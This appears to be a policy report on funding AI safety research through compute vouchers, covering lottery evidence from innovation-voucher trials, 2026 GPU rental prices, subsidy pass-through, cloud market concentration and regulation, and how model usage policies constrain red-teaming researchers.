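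What Works Growth's *How to evaluate innovation* gave the trial four out of five for quality. Random assignment was the trial's main strength. But firms reported their own results, often in broad bands. Also, 78% of the winners answered every survey, compared with 52% of the losers.

A Dutch trial in 2004 had a similar immediate effect. The government offered 100 vouchers worth €7,500 each for research by universities and other public institutes. Firms didn't have to contribute money or submit a project plan, and 1,044 applied on the first day, so a notary drew lots. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) reports on interviews with 71 winners and 242 losers. During the voucher period, 87% of the winners commissioned research, compared with 8% of the losers. Of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that would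 not otherwise have happened, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused. About 11% of the winners who commissioned research had brought forward a project they already planned.

Later studies disagree about what happened next. *The effectiveness of the innovation voucher 2004 and 2005* (Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen, 2007) found some improvement in production processes but no effect on new products. Winners did not work with public institutes more often over the following year and a half. But about half of the 2004 winners did not respond to the survey, and those who did may have been unrepresentative.

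*The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020) used official business records instead. It reports that twelve years after the lottery, winners had 12% more research and development hours and 12% more employment than losers, and were more likely to have survived. Using records avoids missing survey answers. A firm could also do more research of its own without returning to a public institute. But the employment result looks very large. The average applicant in 2004 had about 20 employees, so a €7,500 voucher would have created more than two lasting jobs per firm. Roelandt and van der Wiel also worked for the ministry behind the scheme, and their summary gives no margins of error.

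### What carries over to research compute

In both lotteries, restricted vouchers led people to buy something they would otherwise rarely have bought, since only 8% to 12% of the losers went ahead without one. Compute vouchers would probably have a similar effect on researchers who have no money for chips or API access, such as the many academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey who had no cloud budget. The effect would be much smaller among teams that already rent chips every month, so an issuer shouldn't assume that eight in ten compute vouchers will produce extra research.

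The mixed long-term results matter less for research than for business support. A firm that stops innovating after one project may soon lose the benefit, but a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model has produced something useful even if she never rents compute again. But neither trial measured the quality of research, so a quick experiment with an obvious result could count as a success in either trial.

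Voucher size may influence project size too. Of the 61 Dutch winners who reported their project's cost, 44 gave exactly €7,500. A researcher with $20,000 to spend may design a $20,000 experiment when a $6,000 one would answer the question, especially if she must return what she doesn't use. Asking applicants for a cost estimate before telling them the maximum award would reduce this temptation, at least in the first round.

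An issuer could directly measure how much research vouchers add by awarding them by lottery among qualified applicants. It could follow winners and losers for two years and compare how many completed their proposed study, how much compute they used from all sources, and how independent reviewers rated the results. Suppose half the losers complete their studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among the winners, the trial would need about 93 people in each group, and the winners' $20,000 vouchers would total $1.9 million. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 387 people in each group and $7.7 million in vouchers. Even the Alignment Project attracted only about 800 applications, so the larger trial might need almost every qualified applicant in the field.

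## What a voucher buys when capacity is scarce

The research budgets above use a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. An H100 rented for about that much in January 2026, but reported prices in October ranged from $2.74 to $4.50. Some buyers could not rent the chips they wanted even when they offered more than the going rate. A voucher holder may therefore get fewer hours than the issuer planned, or wait months to use any of them.

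### Rental prices in 2026

The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports figures from Silicon Data, which publishes an index of GPU rental prices. By those figures, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. Rents usually fall as chips age, but in 2026 they rose even for the six-year-old A100.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. The first, $2.74, comes from completed rentals at neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The second, $3.53, is the median of 36 rates that 34 providers advertised for on-demand use, which is hourly rental with no commitment.

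The median advertised price is 29% higher than the transaction index, partly because the index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate discounts. The advertised median also counts a small provider's listing as heavily as a big one's, and it may include rates that nobody has paid. A voucher holder placing a small order should expect to pay closer to the advertised price.

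Some providers charge even more. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table lists its prices alongside the other measures.

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | When | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Just under $2, rising to nearly $3 | January to August | Silicon Data index |
| H100 | $2.74 | 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals |
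| H100 | $3.53 | 12–18 October | Median advertised rate |
| H100 | $3.85, rising to $4.50 | 1 October | Nebius, on demand |
| H200 | $4.50, rising to $5.40 | 1 October | Nebius, on demand |
| B200 | Just under $5, rising to $5.50–5.80 | January to August | Silicon Data index |
| B200 | $7.15, rising to $8.50 | 1 October | Nebius, on demand |
| B300 | $7.85, rising to $9.50 | 1 October | Nebius, on demand |

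EconoTimes doesn't name the indexes it used, but other evidence fits its lower figure of $2.74. Asianet Newsable reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from the index publisher Ornn. A 35% rise from just under $2 gives about $2.70. However, the $2.74 may also come from Ornn, in which case the two figures aren't independent.

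The measures differ more for newer chips. Ornn's data show B200 rents up 120% since January and H200 rents up 160%, while Silicon Data's B200 figures imply a rise of less than 20% by August. Rents may have climbed steeply after August, but the two publishers may also be measuring different things. Silicon Data (2025) adjusts its indexes for the connections between chips, cluster size, location and differences in machine performance. An issuer planning a budget needs to know which of these a published price includes.

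By early December the rise showed signs of ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prices on some long leases fell by 30% to 40% within weeks and that some AI companies began reselling time they couldn't use. However, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that the main indexes stayed fairly steady, although they draw mostly on neoclouds and so miss much of what the largest cloud companies charge. About $3 per H100-hour still looks like a reasonable planning price, though it could well be too high or too low.

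The price of API access fell while GPU rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and GPU rents diverged during the year, and Faisal describes a continuing fall in the price of using models. A voucher for tokens therefore bought more than before, except perhaps for tests of flagship models, while a voucher for chips bought less.

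### How many hours are left

A $50,000 award buys 25,000 GPU-hours at $2.00 an hour. At $2.88, a price between the January level and the rates advertised in the autumn, the same award buys about 17,400, or 31% fewer.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours from $50,000 |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | 25,000 |
| $2.74 | 18,200 |
| $2.88 | 17,400 |
| $3.53 | 14,200 |
| $4.50 | 11,100 |

At $2 an hour, the non-profit researcher who planned to study four open-weight models finished with $5,340 to spare. At $2.88, her 14,800 hours of research runs cost about $42,600 instead of $29,600, and the weekend of idle chips costs $1,380. The broker's fee, storage and downloads are unchanged, so her total is about $58,100. Her voucher runs out after the third model, and she has to find another $8,100 or drop the fourth.

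If the issuer promises 25,000 GPU-hours instead of dollars, it pays $50,000 at the lower price and $72,000 at the higher one. A programme with $5 million for 100 such vouchers would need another $2.2 million at the higher price. Without a reserve, it could honour only 69 of them, and the researchers at the back of the queue would get no compute.

The price could also fall. If it dropped 35% from $2.88, a researcher with $50,000 could buy 26,700 hours, more than she could in January. If her voucher were counted in hours, the issuer would keep that saving.

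An issuer can't spread the risk of a price rise by awarding more vouchers, because a rise affects all of them at once. But it can cope better than most researchers, because it can hold back some of its budget or postpone the next round, whereas a researcher halfway through an experiment may have to abandon it. The issuer could also get providers to fix their prices in advance. Providers would probably charge extra for this, and if rental prices rose they would be tempted to serve better-paying customers first, so the contract would have to fix delivery dates too.

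### Small orders in a thin market

A market is thin when so few people buy or sell a product that trades are rare and prices unreliable. Dozens of providers advertise single H100s by the hour, so that market is not thin. But a safety researcher may need 64 connected H100s for three weeks in April, and perhaps only a handful of providers could supply them.

Part of the difficulty is that short contracts are harder to get than they were earlier in the AI boom, when companies could rent clusters from Amazon Web Services and others without a long commitment. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, cloud providers have moved to multi-year contracts and often ask for as much as 30% upfront, and some require start-ups to find a guarantor. The New Indian Express says that large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term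 agreements, which leaves small buyers with less bargaining power.

A one-year rental with a 30% deposit is useless to most voucher holders. One model in the interpretability study takes 3,700 GPU-hours, or about 19 days on an eight-GPU server. Renting that server for a year at $2.88 per GPU-hour would cost about $202,000, and the researcher would use it only 5% of the time. The deposit alone would be $60,500, more than her whole voucher.

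Some experiments also need many chips at once. To train a large model, a researcher splits it across chips that exchange data at every step, so the chips need fast connections and must all be free at the same time. She can't replace a 64-chip cluster with eight chips from each of eight providers. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025, a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator looked for 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. The run would have needed about 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $350,000 at $2 an hour, seven times the value of a $50,000 voucher.

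Many interpretability and fine-tuning studies avoid this problem because they run on one chip or one server. They may also be getting cheaper to run. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that doesn't depend on a fast network, but rising for large, well-connected clusters. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* rightly treats this as one seller's view. If he is right, nearly every voucher purchase would be of the kind that is getting cheaper.

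Shortages get worse before conference deadlines, because many machine-learning researchers submit to the same few conferences and run their last experiments in the same weeks. CAIS warns users of its cluster that it may be impossible to reserve GPUs before these deadlines. The cluster's scheduling software also gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips, and it stops any job after 48 hours unless staff have approved a longer run.

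Researchers with vouchers would face the same peaks in demand. At $2.88 an hour, $5 million buys 1.74 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 200 chips all year. But if voucher holders wanted to use 30% of those hours in the month before one deadline, they would need more than 700 chips that month. Commercial customers rent so many chips that academic deadlines probably have little effect on the whole market, but a broker with a short list of approved providers could easily run out of chips.

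Evidence from China and India suggests that extra money doesn't always secure compute. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per eight-chip server for a three-month rental in early September 2026. The customer found no supplier, although a batch of similar servers had recently rented for 85,000 yuan each. The publisher concluded that availability had become a tighter constraint than price. This was a single failed deal, the first of its kind that the publisher had recorded in that round of price rises.

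In Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026), Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures says that cloud credits make compute affordable for young companies in their first year but don't guarantee access to it. Investors and founders describe waits of three to four months. Some of these waits are for chips that companies have bought, so they don't show how long companies wait to rent them. Still, these companies have money restricted to compute, much like a voucher, and some can't spend it when they need to. A four-month wait would use up a third of a one-year voucher's term.

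### How much of a subsidy reaches the buyer

A subsidy lets buyers rent more chips, which pushes up the price unless providers can easily supply more. Pass-through is the share of the subsidy that reaches the buyer as a lower net price. In a competitive market, it depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage by which providers increase the hours they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which buyers increase their use when the price they pay falls by 1%.

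Suppose every buyer receives a small subsidy of s per GPU-hour. The provider's price starts at p and rises by Δp, so the buyer's net price falls by s − Δp. Supply and demand then change by these proportions:

increase in supply = e × Δp ÷ p

increase in demand = d × (s − Δp) ÷ p

In a balanced market the two increases must be equal, so e × Δp = d × (s − Δp). Rearranging gives:

rise in the provider's price = s × d ÷ (e + d)

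Pass-through is the remaining share, e ÷ (e + d).

If the elasticity of supply (e) is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand (d) is 1, the provider's price rises by two-thirds of the subsidy, and the buyer pays less by the remaining third. For an H100 that rents for $3.00 an hour, a subsidy of 30 cents an hour raises the provider's price to $3.20, and the buyer pays $2.90 after the subsidy. Total hours rented grow by about 3%.

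A demand elasticity of 1 describes someone with a fixed budget, since a 10% increase in price cuts the hours she can afford by about a tenth. The supply elasticity, e, is only an assumption. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* calls it limited but doesn't estimate it. A shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027, makes it harder to add capacity quickly. If providers couldn't add any hours at all, e would be zero and the whole subsidy would go to them. If they had plenty of idle chips and e were 4, buyers would keep 80% of it.

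These results apply when the subsidy covers the whole market. Vouchers for safety research would cover a tiny part of it, so they are easier to treat as a small addition to demand. If they increase the demand for chips by a fraction k at the old price, the price rises by about k ÷ (e + d).

Nebius alone earned $575 million from its AI cloud in the second quarter of 2026, or $2.3 billion at an annual rate. A $5 million voucher programme equals about 0.2% of that. Even if Nebius were the entire rental market, the vouchers would raise a price of $2.88 by less than half a cent, so voucher holders would keep nearly all the benefit.

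The same programme could noticeably raise prices at a short list of approved providers. Suppose they have 1,000 H100s between them for short rentals, all in use, and the vouchers add demand for 200 more. With the same elasticities, the price rises by 0.2 ÷ 1.5, or 13%, from $2.88 to $3.26. The increase would be smaller if ordinary customers could easily move elsewhere and free up chips for voucher holders. If d were 10 instead of 1, the price would rise by only 2%.

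The approved list should therefore include providers with many other customers, and the rules for joining it shouldn't exclude most of the market. These calculations assume that providers compete, and a single seller would set its price differently.

### Compute vouchers in Chinese cities

China has the largest known compute voucher schemes, and they began during a shortage. US export controls had cut Chinese companies off from the best Nvidia chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance limited rentals and kept most of their stock for their own use and for important clients, according to OODA Loop. Cloud companies also cancelled contracts with smaller AI developers. At least 17 city governments responded by pledging vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000.

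The Foreign Policy Research Institute traces China's national support for compute vouchers to a December 2023 meeting, after which the country's main planning agency included them in its guidance for a data-centre programme. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* says a December 2024 policy introduced them, but it also reports that Chengdu's scheme began in 2023, so the later policy probably spread an existing idea.

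Shanghai allocated 600 million yuan (about $84 million) to vouchers that pay up to 80% of a user's rental fees, which would fund around 600 vouchers at $140,000 each. Zhejiang province offered to cover up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in costs. Most of the money in these schemes is for companies, but Chengdu pledged 100 million yuan for research institutions, and Shenzhen has reportedly set aside 500 million yuan for a scheme that universities can also use.

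By the formula above, vouchers were poorly suited to the original shortage. The big technology companies had withdrawn their chips from the rental market and had little reason to bring them back for a slightly higher price, so e was probably close to zero. When e is that low, a voucher can help a small company outbid an unsubsidised competitor, but if every small company has one, vouchers mostly raise rents.

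Conditions were different in the many data centres China built over the following years. Tom's Hardware reports that some ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity and describes the vouchers as a way to fill them. An operator with idle machines can supply many more hours at little extra cost, so most of the subsidy should reach the buyer. Scarcity and idle capacity could exist at once, because companies did not necessarily want the idle machines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Chinese-made chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, and a voucher holder might have to rewrite her code to use them.

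There may be less spare capacity now. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market reported that a supplier in eastern China wanted 20,000 yuan a month for a server with Chinese-made 910B chips, a third more than the online price. The supplier refused a discount even for a one-year commitment.

Beijing has concentrated on model vouchers, which pay for using existing models. In Beijing E-Town, a development zone, the subsidy comes on top of a discount the zone gets by buying collectively. A single platform, run with the cloud service of the technology company JD, offers both commercial and open-weight models and sends one bill. It checks a company's credit and other records automatically, so the company doesn't have to sign a separate agreement with each supplier. A safety researcher would value that simplicity, but Chinese model vouchers cover only foundation models registered with China's internet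 regulator. A study comparing Chinese and American models would need other funding for the unregistered ones.

No Chinese city seems to have published how many vouchers its companies redeemed, what they paid per GPU-hour or how often they broke the rules. Without these figures, we can't check whether the subsidies lowered net prices. The 80% subsidy also creates an opportunity for fraud, although no confirmed case appears to be public. If a company and a data centre inflated a bill of 1 million yuan to 2 million, the city would pay 1.6 million. That would cover the real cost and leave them 600,000 yuan to share. Beijing E-Town's platform makes this harder because it deducts the subsidy as the company uses each model.

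*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that charges two competing companies to fine-tune and use its AI model, which they then build into products they sell. In this setting, a compute subsidy benefits consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are low. When those costs are high, policies that make the two companies compete harder on price work better.

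Qian and colleagues expect computing costs to fall over time, which would make subsidies more effective. Rents rose during 2026 instead, which weakens the case for subsidising companies, at least until rents come down. Qian and colleagues' results apply much less to research vouchers, because they measure the benefit to consumers who buy a product, while the main benefit of a safety study goes to people who never pay for it. But they also find that the developer, the companies and the consumers can all gain from a subsidy under some conditions. This may carry over to research vouchers, in which case a scheme could be worthwhile even if providers keep part of the money.

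### Reserving chips and pooling orders

An issuer could rent a cluster for a year and let voucher holders book time on it. Some venture capital firms already reserve clusters and rent the capacity to start-ups they have backed, and Y Combinator launched its own shared cluster in July 2026. Other investors guarantee a start-up's contract with a provider, which costs them nothing unless the start-up fails to pay.

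A reservation gives researchers access to linked chips, but the issuer pays for idle hours. Suppose the issuer can reserve H100s at $2.74 an hour, while researchers would pay $3.53 for the same chips on demand. The reservation saves money only if researchers use at least 78% of the hours. If they use 60%, each hour used costs $4.57, slightly more than Nebius charges. The issuer could also end up like the AI companies that signed long leases and are now trying to resell them.

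The issuer would be safer reserving only what researchers will use in an ordinary month. If a programme needs 200 chips on average and many more before deadlines, the issuer might reserve 100 and buy the rest as needed. Researchers should also be free to spend their vouchers elsewhere, because otherwise the scheme becomes an allocation on a rented cluster.

Pooling combines many small orders into one that a provider will take seriously. Suppose 17 researchers each need an eight-chip server for three weeks. If they buy separately, they need 17 short contracts. If they take turns, they can use one server for 51 weeks, and the broker can sign a single one-year contract. This doesn't work if all 17 want the server in the same month.

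SpaceX's prices suggest that small customers can pay a large premium. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The new price is closer to what its largest customers pay, so small customers had apparently been paying at least a quarter more than the largest ones. Committing for longer may save much less than being a large customer. In Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, a supplier's five-year quote for 128 servers is only 3.4% below another supplier's price for a one-year lease.

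A broker could find capacity as well as combine orders. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, has a small team that tracks available GPUs, compares contract terms and introduces its companies to suppliers. San Francisco Compute inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, including clusters too small to interest the biggest customers. A broker for safety research could also buy time from AI companies that have idle chips between training runs. It would need to check each provider's security, since Hindustan Times reports that desperate start-ups have signed with providers that lack proper protection. It should also tell researchers who owns the chips, in case the owner is a company they are studying.

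Universities with spare capacity at night could also join the approved list and add to the supply of short rentals. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a university in north-western China charges 1.2 yuan an hour for a smaller Nvidia chip, the 4090, while a commercial platform charges 1.92. The university's price may include a subsidy, so it doesn't prove that universities run chips more cheaply.

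### Indexing prices and shifting demand

An issuer could link the dollar value of a voucher to a published index of GPU rental prices. If the index rises by 10%, the unspent balance also rises by 10%. A researcher can then plan her experiment in GPU-hours and still look for a cheaper provider.

The choice of index affects how many hours a voucher buys. If the issuer sets the voucher's value at 25,000 hours times the transaction price of $2.74, the researcher gets $68,500, which buys only 19,400 hours at the advertised price of $3.53. It would be better to start from a price that a provider has quoted her and adjust the award by the percentage change in the index. Even then, an H100 index would have given little protection to someone using H200s, whose rents rose more than four times as fast in Ornn's data. The voucher's terms should also specify what happens if the publisher revises its method,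 as Silicon Data did in December 2025 when it recalculated its past prices.

Full indexing makes the issuer's costs open-ended, much as a promise of GPU-hours does. To limit this, the issuer could cover half of any increase above 10%, up to a fixed maximum. If the index rose 44%, from $2.00 to $2.88 per GPU-hour, an unspent $50,000 voucher would gain 17%, or $8,500. The researcher could then buy about 20,300 GPU-hours instead of 17,400.

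Indexing vouchers to the price of compute can also worsen a shortage. A researcher with a fixed dollar budget uses fewer hours when the price rises, which frees chips for others. If her voucher grows with the price, she has less reason to cut back. Where vouchers work only at a few approved providers, this would push prices up further without increasing the supply of chips.

Flexible timing reduces the peak demand that makes chips scarce. CAIS reviews projects in February, June and October, just after the main conference deadlines. A voucher issuer could start its awards in those months, when more chips should be free, and offer extra hours to researchers who avoid the busiest weeks. If a provider has no chips available for four months, the issuer should extend the voucher by four months.

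Researchers could also accept machines that the provider can take back at short notice. This suits jobs that regularly save their progress, such as recording a model's activity one batch of text at a time. But a lower hourly price can still lead to a higher bill if the job takes longer. In an example from tradingcenter.it, a customer gets a 10% discount but needs 120 hours instead of 100 to finish the job, and so pays 8% more. A broker should therefore compare the cost of completed experiments, including any work repeated because of interruptions.

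Some safety work can't wait until demand for compute falls. A researcher testing a new open-weight model for dangerous abilities may want results within days, before many people have downloaded it. The issuer could keep part of its reserved capacity for urgent tests and let other researchers use it on condition that they stop when someone needs it for an urgent test.

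## What changes when there are only a few providers

Dozens of companies rent out H100s, so a voucher holder who dislikes one company can try another. But all of these companies depend on Nvidia for the chip, and anyone who wants to test a closed model has to deal with its owner. When there are fewer sellers, they can keep more of a voucher's value and have more control over how the researcher uses the voucher.

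### Chips, cloud services and models

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that researchers can rent. All the rental prices in the previous section are for Nvidia chips. Nvidia also designed all 256 chips in the CAIS cluster and 5,448 (84%) of the 6,472 chips in the UK's AIRR. Estimates of its share of the whole market differ depending on whether they include the chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. AMD and Intel sell alternatives, but to use them researchers may have to rewrite code that relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

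In cloud services, the best evidence comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which completed an investigation of the British market in July 2025. It found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on cloud services, which came to £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* gives Google's share as 5–10%. The two leaders have smaller shares elsewhere:

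| Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, CMA decision of 2025 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Europe, reported in late 2026 | 30% | 25% | Not given |
| World, first quarter of 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% |

The world figures come from Statista, as reported in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The European figures come from the European Commission, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

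All these market shares include cloud services for websites, databases and company software, so they make GPU rental look more concentrated than it is. But a voucher issuer can still limit researchers to a few large providers through its own rules. For example, CloudBank's four providers include AWS, Microsoft and Google but none of the specialist firms that rent out GPUs.

Market shares matter much less for closed models, because a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra sabotages its work can't test a competitor's model instead. She may be able to use a closed model through a cloud company that resells it, but the owner still decides who may sell it and on what terms.

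### How a single seller prices a subsidised model

In a competitive market, the share of a subsidy that reaches the buyer depends on how easily providers can supply more. A single seller also chooses its price. Suppose a developer has a constant cost of c for each million tokens it supplies and receives a price of P. The issuer pays s of that price, so buyers pay P − s. If demand is a straight line, then:

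tokens sold (in millions) = a − b × (P − s)

When the developer raises P by a small amount, it earns slightly more on every token it sells but loses some sales, each of which would have earned it P − c. Its profit is highest when these two effects balance:

a − b × (P − s) = b × (P − c)

Solving for P gives:

P = (a ÷ b + c + s) ÷ 2

Each extra dollar of subsidy therefore raises the developer's price by 50 cents and lowers the buyer's by 50 cents. With a = 100, b = 5 and a cost of $4, a subsidy of $4 per million tokens has these effects:

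| | No subsidy | $4 subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Price the developer receives | $12 | $14 |
| Price buyers pay | $12 | $10 |
| Tokens sold | 40 million | 50 million |
| Developer's profit | $320 | $500 |
| Cost to the issuer | $0 | $200 |

The issuer spends $200, and the developer's profit rises by $180. Buyers gain $90, mostly by saving $2 on each of the 40 units of a million tokens they would have bought anyway. These gains total more than $200 because the original price put off buyers who valued a million tokens at more than the $4 they cost to supply. If several companies could supply the same model for $4, competition would already have brought the price down to $4, and buyers would get the whole subsidy.

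The even split depends on the shape of demand. If a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by 3%, then by the same reasoning a single seller would lower the buyer's price by $1.50 for each dollar of subsidy. Nobody seems to have measured how safety researchers respond to API prices, so the figure of one half is only an illustration.

### Published prices and research rates

The calculation also assumes that every buyer gets the subsidy, but voucher holders would be a tiny share of a large developer's customers. If the developer charges everyone the same published price and voucher holders account for a share w of demand, the price rises by only w × s ÷ 2. With 0.1% of demand and a $4 subsidy, the increase is a fifth of a cent per million tokens, so researchers keep nearly all of the benefit.

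Vouchers still pay the developer's usual profit margin. At the published price of $12 per million tokens in this example, two-thirds of a voucher goes to the developer as profit. This is a reason to negotiate a research rate. If a researcher could not otherwise have bought any tokens, the developer gains from selling to her at any price above its $4 cost. A $50,000 voucher buys 4.2 billion tokens at $12 but 8.3 billion at $6.

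A developer could also charge voucher holders more than the published price. A researcher whose voucher works for only one model will probably spend the full $50,000 whether a million tokens cost $12 or $24. At $24, the developer receives the same revenue for half the tokens. The broker's contract should therefore make the published price the maximum.

The broker has little power to demand a discount, because even $5 million of vouchers would be a small sale for a large developer. If the broker gets one, the contract should fix the rate for the voucher's full term and apply it to all holders, whatever they study. Otherwise, the developer could withdraw the discount from someone whose results it disliked.

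### Why customers stay with one provider

Fewer than 1% of British customers change cloud provider each year, according to a CMA finding reported by TechRadar. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* adds that small and medium-sized customers seldom use more than one provider. The CMA also found obstacles that would keep dissatisfied customers from leaving, so the low switching rate may not mean that customers are satisfied.

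One obstacle to switching providers is the fee for transferring data out, which came to $8,000 for the interpretability researcher's 100 terabytes. Another is incompatible technology. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that the French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical differences between clouds were the most important obstacle. A researcher who has set up her storage, logins and job scheduling with one company's tools may need days to rebuild them elsewhere, and staff who know only those tools need training.

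Fine-tuning a closed model ties the customer more closely to its owner. Qian and colleagues describe how the customer uploads her data to the owner's servers, pays for the fine-tuning, and then pays again whenever she uses the fine-tuned model. The owner doesn't give her the parameters, so she can take her data to a competitor but not the model she paid to fine-tune.

Committed spending can tie a researcher to a provider she didn't choose. Suppose her university has promised to spend $1 million a year with one cloud company in return for a discount and must pay any shortfall. If it is $50,000 short near the end of the year, it has a strong reason to want her $50,000 voucher spent through its account, where it would count toward the commitment. She might get more computing from a specialist firm, but if she went there, the university would owe $50,000 for computing nobody used.

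The CMA also objected to what Microsoft charges rival clouds for its business software. This probably matters less to safety researchers, who mostly use Linux and open-source software.

### What regulators have changed

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps and decided to review progress after six months. Under the commitments described in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies would drop transfer fees for British customers who switch at least one service, and allow at least 180 days for the move. They would also reduce fees for customers who use several clouds, connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's, and take requests from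 customers and competitors for better links.

In October, the CMA reported that both companies had removed the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to competitors', starting with Google's. It still wanted them to make logins and access permissions work better across clouds, and to make it easier to move systems that customers had designed to be portable. By November it was collecting evidence from developers on both problems, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA has not ruled out a formal investigation and plans another update in spring 2027.

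A British researcher who moves her 100 terabytes from AWS to another provider should now avoid the $8,000 charge, but she might still pay to download results to her own disks. The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* explains that AWS refunds the cost of switching through credits, and offers other transfers at cost price only when the data goes to a new provider. The direct connections to Google don't help someone who wants to move to a small GPU specialist.

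Kirkwood notes that the board's choice departed from the inquiry group's advice and prompted debate about whether the CMA was doing enough. Voluntary steps brought changes within six months, but the CMA said it remained to be seen how well the changes would support customer choice. No published switching figures yet show that customers have used them.

The European Union is relying more on binding rules. Its Data Act bans obstacles to switching providers and ends switching fees from 2027, according to Kirkwood. By the end of November 2026, the European Commission was also preparing to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, CNA reports. Once designated, the companies would have six months to meet requirements on compatibility and customer lock-in, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. AWS responded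 that competition in Europe was healthy, and Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growing power.

### A portability rule for vouchers

An issuer doesn't have to wait for regulators. It could require every approved provider to:

- release the unspent part of a voucher whenever the researcher wants to use it elsewhere;
- let her copy out all her data once without charge, to another provider or to her own disks;
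- run her code in a standard container, which packages a program with the software it needs so that it also works on other clouds;
- accept the broker's login system;
- exclude voucher spending from any minimum that her institution has promised to spend.

Providers would raise hourly prices to recover some of the cost of free downloads, so the rule should cover one full copy, not unlimited transfers. Some providers might refuse to join. AWS and Microsoft could easily do without a $5 million programme, which is less than 0.05% of what British customers spend on cloud services in a year. Smaller providers have more reason to accept, since they gain when customers can leave the largest clouds. A government issuer could gain more leverage by writing the same terms into its own, much larger cloud contracts.

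A researcher studying a closed model can take her prompts, the model's answers and her scoring code to another company, but she can't take the model, so she can only use them there to test a different one.

### Usage policies and suspended accounts

A model owner can also refuse to sell. To use an API, a researcher has to accept a usage policy, which sets out what customers may ask the model to do. These policies generally prohibit attempts to get harmful output, but a safety researcher may need to make such attempts to test the safeguards.

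In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers. They found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws, including work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers could close an account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. He received no refunds and lost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

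The evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Longpre et al. relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues and withheld most details to protect the researchers. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But their sample didn't include people who gave up on a project for fear of suspension, so counting suspensions would understate the effect. Some researchers avoid the most dangerous topics, or wait to see what happens to someone else first.

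Developers' own research programmes don't remove the problem. Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its models, but it holds researchers to the same usage policies as other customers. Anyone who thinks OpenAI has suspended their account by mistake has to appeal through its help centre.

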